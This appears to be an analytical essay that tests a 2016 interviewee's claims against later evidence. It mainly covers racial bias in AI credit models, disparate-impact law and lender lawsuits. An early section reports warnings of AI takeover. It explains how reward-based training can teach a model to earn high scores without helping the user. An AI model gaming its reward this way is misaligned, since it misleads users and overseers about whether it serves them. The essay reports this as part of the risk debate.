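Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had a Stanford doctorate in deep learning, the kind of background the interviewee respects. *Data Sheet—Why We Can Stop Worrying About AI Taking Over* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2017) quotes him saying there was "no credible research path, currently" to AI that sets its own goals and goes crazy. He worried more about software that learns racist or sexist biases from its training data, so he comes closest to the interviewee's combination of views. But he based his argument on the state of research rather than on the credentials of the people who were worried,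 and by saying "currently" he left room to change his mind. By 2026 he was leading Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build AI able to improve itself.

### The debate in 2026

Many of the people now warning about AI build it for a living. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that the researcher spoke after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The resignation suggests that these warnings are not just marketing, although talk of danger can help to sell a product. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

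Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has become more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him in September warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

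Christiano's reason is a modern form of Russell's. Today's chatbots usually understand what a user means, so they aren't much like the greenhouse program. But developers train them by rewarding high scores, and a model can learn to get high scores without helping the user. The badly specified goal then comes from the training, even if the user's instructions are all sensible.

Scepticism also continues in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026), where Kohout draws on years of building and researching AI to argue that the industry's contradictions make more sense once people understand its ideologies. That may explain why a belief spreads, but it can't show whether the belief is true. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address the danger itself. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity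 did, and argue that people can keep control of even very capable AI systems by limiting what they may do and auditing them.

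## The case of lending algorithms and race

The interviewee dismisses fears of killer robots but finds credit models "frightening". The interviewee presumes that lenders advertising AI are racist until they prove otherwise, whether or not they intend to be. In The Next Web's excerpt, the interviewee says SoFi, which refinances the loans of people who went to good colleges, "probably did not set up their business to be super racist" but still lends in a racist way.

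A credit model learns from facts about past borrowers, and some of those facts reveal race. A social media profile, for example, shows a person's name and friends. The interviewee has also seen the share of Black or Hispanic residents in a postcode count for more in a credit model than the borrower's debt-to-income ratio. Deleting such variables doesn't help, because the program will find others that correlate with them.

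Two findings support the point about social media. In the 2010 US census, about 88 percent of people with the surname Washington were Black. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Michal Kosinski and colleagues (2013) studied the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers. Given the likes of one Black and one white American, their model correctly identified which was which 95 percent of the time.

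Nobody can check the remark about debt-to-income ratios without seeing the model, but it is plausible. If two families have the same income and debts but only one has savings, the one with savings is more likely to keep paying after losing a job. If the lender doesn't ask about savings, and white families in the region have more of them, the racial make-up of the postcode will partly stand in for savings. The high ranking of racial make-up would then reflect a gap in the lender's data rather than an effect of race on default.

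### How a postcode brings race back

In an invented example, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for loans in a town with two postcodes, North and South. Of the white applicants, 900 live in the North, while 900 of the Black applicants live in the South. In past data, 6 percent of white borrowers and 14 percent of Black borrowers defaulted in both postcodes, because the Black families had less to fall back on. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is 10 percent or less.

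A model that uses race predicts 6 percent for every white applicant and 14 percent for every Black one. If the lender deletes race and has no other information, the model predicts 10 percent for everybody. The lender then adds the postcode. The North has 900 white and 100 Black applicants, so its predicted rate is (900 × 6% + 100 × 14%) ÷ 1,000, or 6.8 percent. The same calculation for the South gives 13.2 percent, and the lender turns down everyone who lives there.

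| What the model knows | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Neither race nor postcode | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Postcode only | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

Using the postcode restores 80 of the 100 points, although race is not an input to the model. It also hurts the 100 white applicants in the South, who are as likely to repay as those in the North.

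The interviewee asks how far down the chain a lender must go, from race to its correlates and then to "correlates of correlates". A more useful test than distance from race is whether a variable still predicts repayment among people of the same race. In the invented town, the postcode fails this test because it predicts nothing once race is known. A record of missed payments would usually pass, even though it also correlates with race.

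The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy along these lines in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The lender includes race while fitting the model, so that other variables don't absorb its effect, and then scores every applicant as if they all had the same race. In the invented town, the postcode would get no weight and everyone would score 10 percent. However, the lender needs to know its past borrowers' race, and US rules generally stop lenders from asking about it outside mortgages.

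### Who answers for an amoral machine

The interviewee is offended "as a mathematician" by the idea that "literally amoral" machines are doing something wrong when they follow instructions. The program is blameless, but "we as a society" is a vague description of who gives the instructions. The lender's staff choose what to predict, which past loans to learn from and where to put the cut-off. In the invented town, they could eliminate the gap by raising the cut-off to 14 percent. Someone at the company decides whether this change is worth making, given that it would increase the number of loans from 1,000 to 2,000 and the default rate from 6.8 to 10 percent.

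Logic's interviewer compares the argument to Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), and the interviewee agrees. O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund and then as a data scientist, argued that people trust algorithms to be objective, but the algorithms often reinforce inequality. The Harvard Gazette (2016) described the models in her account as opinions and biases "disguised as empirical fact".

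O'Neil is stricter about responsibility than the interviewee. She says in *When Algorithms Work Against Us* (Light, 2016) that she embeds her values in every algorithm she builds, and that companies point to the algorithm to keep responsibility "at arm's length". She also admits that evidence of harm was "really hard to come by", because people turned down because of a secret score may never learn that it exists. This is the best reason for something like the interviewee's presumption, since it is reasonable to make the lender test a model that only the lender can see.

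O'Neil hoped a new agency would audit the most important kinds of algorithm, but thought auditing them all was neither feasible nor desirable. The interviewee imagined a federal regulator examining the algorithm and its inputs every time anyone is assessed for anything, and called this an extreme.

### The law before and after July 2026

The two most relevant federal laws are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers housing, including mortgages. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, national origin and other grounds in 1976. Both laws forbid disparate treatment, or treating applicants worse because of their race. A lender does this if it marks applicants down for being Black, or if it deliberately uses postcodes to exclude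 Black applicants.

The interviewee worries mostly about models that find the postcode without anyone intending it. This is disparate impact, which the Supreme Court first accepted in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case. A claimant must first show that a rule burdens one group more than others. The company must then show that the rule serves a legitimate business need. Even if it does, the claimant can win by showing that a less harmful rule would serve the need as well. This resembles the interviewee's presumption, except that the lender must justify its rule only after someone has shown a disparity.

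The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes federal credit rules, removed this "effects test" effective 21 July 2026. It had been in the rules since 1977. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act contains no language about effects, and that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original rules, relied only on reports from Congress. One of those reports, from the Senate in 1976, says that courts and agencies are "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows claims based on effects.

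The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overrule that. In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own regulations on the subject and leaving interpretation to the courts. The deletion was still only a proposal when HUD (2026) published a further notice in August. Someone whom a model turns down for a mortgage can therefore still bring a federal claim over an unintended effect, while someone turned down for a student loan would first have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

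Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to do that. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others, including SolasAI, sued in Washington in May. SolasAI sells software for finding bias in models, so it has a commercial interest in the old rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the new rule during the case and that written arguments run into January 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the plaintiffs may well lose. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on 29 October.

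The main objection to disparate impact is that it pushes organisations to count people by race and then adjust the results. HUD makes this argument about its rules for recipients of federal money. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar one against a new state rule, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The objection is partly right, because a lender can't reliably find a proxy for race without data or estimates of race. But a lender with two models that predict default equally well can adopt the one with the smaller racial gap and still apply the same model to every applicant.

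The interviewee said that either a regulator must list the permitted variables or "we need to change the law". The federal government has since changed its rules in a way that makes unintended proxies easier to use, but some states are keeping the older approach. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending.

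### The advertisement and the hidden house

The interviewee remembers a SoFi advertisement during the Super Bowl that used the words "We discriminate". SoFi did run a commercial during the February 2016 game. It sorted people into those who were "great" and those who weren't, under the slogan "Great loans for great people". Nothing confirms that it included the words "We discriminate", which may be the interviewee's own summary of the commercial. In any case, lenders may legally discriminate between good and bad credit risks.

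The interviewee also says, wrongly, that Rocket Mortgage, an online lender, "legally can't tell where your house is". The house secures the loan, so the lender has to establish what it is worth and who owns it. Federal law also requires most mortgage lenders to report which census tract the property is in.

A similar claim is true. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two government-controlled companies that back a large share of US mortgages. In *Regional Redistribution through the US Mortgage Market*, Erik Hurst and colleagues (2016) found that interest rates on loans backed by these companies did not vary with local default risk, while rates on comparable private loans did. A lender that plans to sell a loan to either company has little reason to base the interest rate on the property's address, even though it knows the address.

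### Whether algorithmic lenders discriminate more

"Racist" could mean that a lender treats equally risky people differently, or that its decisions leave one racial group worse off. The second is true of almost all American lending, with or without AI, because income, savings and credit history differ by race. Most studies try to measure the first.

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues found a way to separate discrimination from default risk in mortgage pricing. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take over the risk of default for a fee, set by a table based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. If two borrowers fall in the same cell of that table, default risk can't justify charging one of them more. In the 2019 working paper of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid 0.079 percentage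 points more interest on loans to buy a home, or about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 loan, and 0.036 points more on refinancing. The gap was about 40 percent smaller at FinTech lenders than at lenders who met customers face to face.

The version published in 2022 was less favourable to FinTech. FinTech lenders' gaps were about the same as other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The working paper suggests that lenders may charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. A program designed only to maximise profit could easily learn to do that, much as the interviewee describes.

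In *Predictably Unequal?*, Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) used data on millions of US mortgages to compare a traditional statistical model of default with a machine-learning model. The newer model predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from it. In a simulated market, it widened the differences in interest rates between groups. The researchers traced this mainly to the model's more flexible use of permitted information, such as income and credit score, and much less to its ability to predict who was Black or Hispanic. That counts against the interviewee's emphasis on proxies, because a lender could remove every proxy for race and still widen the gap.

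Poor data may contribute more to lending disparities than variables that act as proxies for race. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predict default less accurately for groups that lenders have historically underserved, partly because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally accurate would cut disparities in mortgage approvals by about half. Lenders that collect more data could therefore help these borrowers.

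Algorithms have done better than people in some settings. During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed loans to small firms, so lenders bore no credit risk but still chose whom to serve. Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated FinTech lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated loan processing, they also lent more to Black-owned firms. This is good evidence that removing a biased loan officer helps, but it is weak evidence about credit scoring, because the lenders didn't have to predict default.

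Chatbots have introduced a more direct form of racial bias. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave chatbot models real loan applications and varied only the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. Because the models responded to race itself, the researchers could detect the bias by changing one word, whereas bias that works through postcodes is harder to detect.

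"Absolutely, 100%" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Some automated lenders have been fairer than their human competitors and others about as fair, depending on the type of loan.

### The ten-year forecast

In November 2016, the interviewee predicted a court case within ten years and said they wouldn't be surprised if SoFi lost one for discrimination. In May 2020, Ruben Juarez and others sued SoFi, alleging that it had refused them loans because they were neither US citizens nor permanent residents with full green cards. Some had temporary green cards. Others, including Juarez, had DACA status, which protects from deportation certain people who were brought to the country as children.

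SoFi tried to move the dispute to private arbitration, but a judge refused in April 2021, as Doherty (2021) reports in *Lender Must Face DACA Holder's Discrimination Suit In Court*. The two sides then settled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2022) sets out a fund of $155,000 for an estimated 690 people, with $3,000 for each refused application from California and $1,000 for each one from elsewhere. SoFi also agreed to judge such applicants on the same terms as citizens. In June 2023, the judge approved $300,000 for the plaintiffs' lawyers and held that Juarez was not entitled to money from the fund, according to Law360's *Juarez v. Social Finance, Inc. et al*.

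SoFi did face a discrimination case within the ten years, but it settled and no court found against it. The plaintiffs objected to an eligibility rule that could have been applied without an algorithm, not to the use of race or a proxy that a model had discovered. The practice wasn't unique to FinTech. Discover, a conventional bank, agreed to pay $979,500 over similar claims, as MALDEF's *Discover agrees to settle class action lending discrimination suit* (2024) reports. There is no known lawsuit alleging that SoFi's models discriminated by race.

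The interviewee was closer to right about Earnest, the other lender named alongside SoFi. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), Earnest's model used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to stop using college default rates and to drop a separate rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

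The interviewee described almost exactly this mechanism, but with postcodes instead of colleges. Earnest had used AI models to judge applicants since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M over AI* (2025), so such software was already in use when the interviewee spoke. The office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary decisions by its own staff. The interviewee and Logic's interviewer agreed that such models simply describe society, but if this allegation is true, Earnest's models also copied its employees. These remain allegations, and the matter ended in an assurance of discontinuance, a formal promise that takes the place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

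Upstart, an online lender that the interviewee doesn't mention, had a similar dispute without a lawsuit. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared Upstart's loan offers to hypothetical graduates who were identical except for their college. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay about $3,500 more over a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model.

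In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart's own tests, in which the company's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 percent lower, with gains for every racial group tested. Those gains are compatible with Relman Colfax's finding that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones. The firm looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. Its final report, in March 2024, described an impasse between the firm and Upstart over how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer result.
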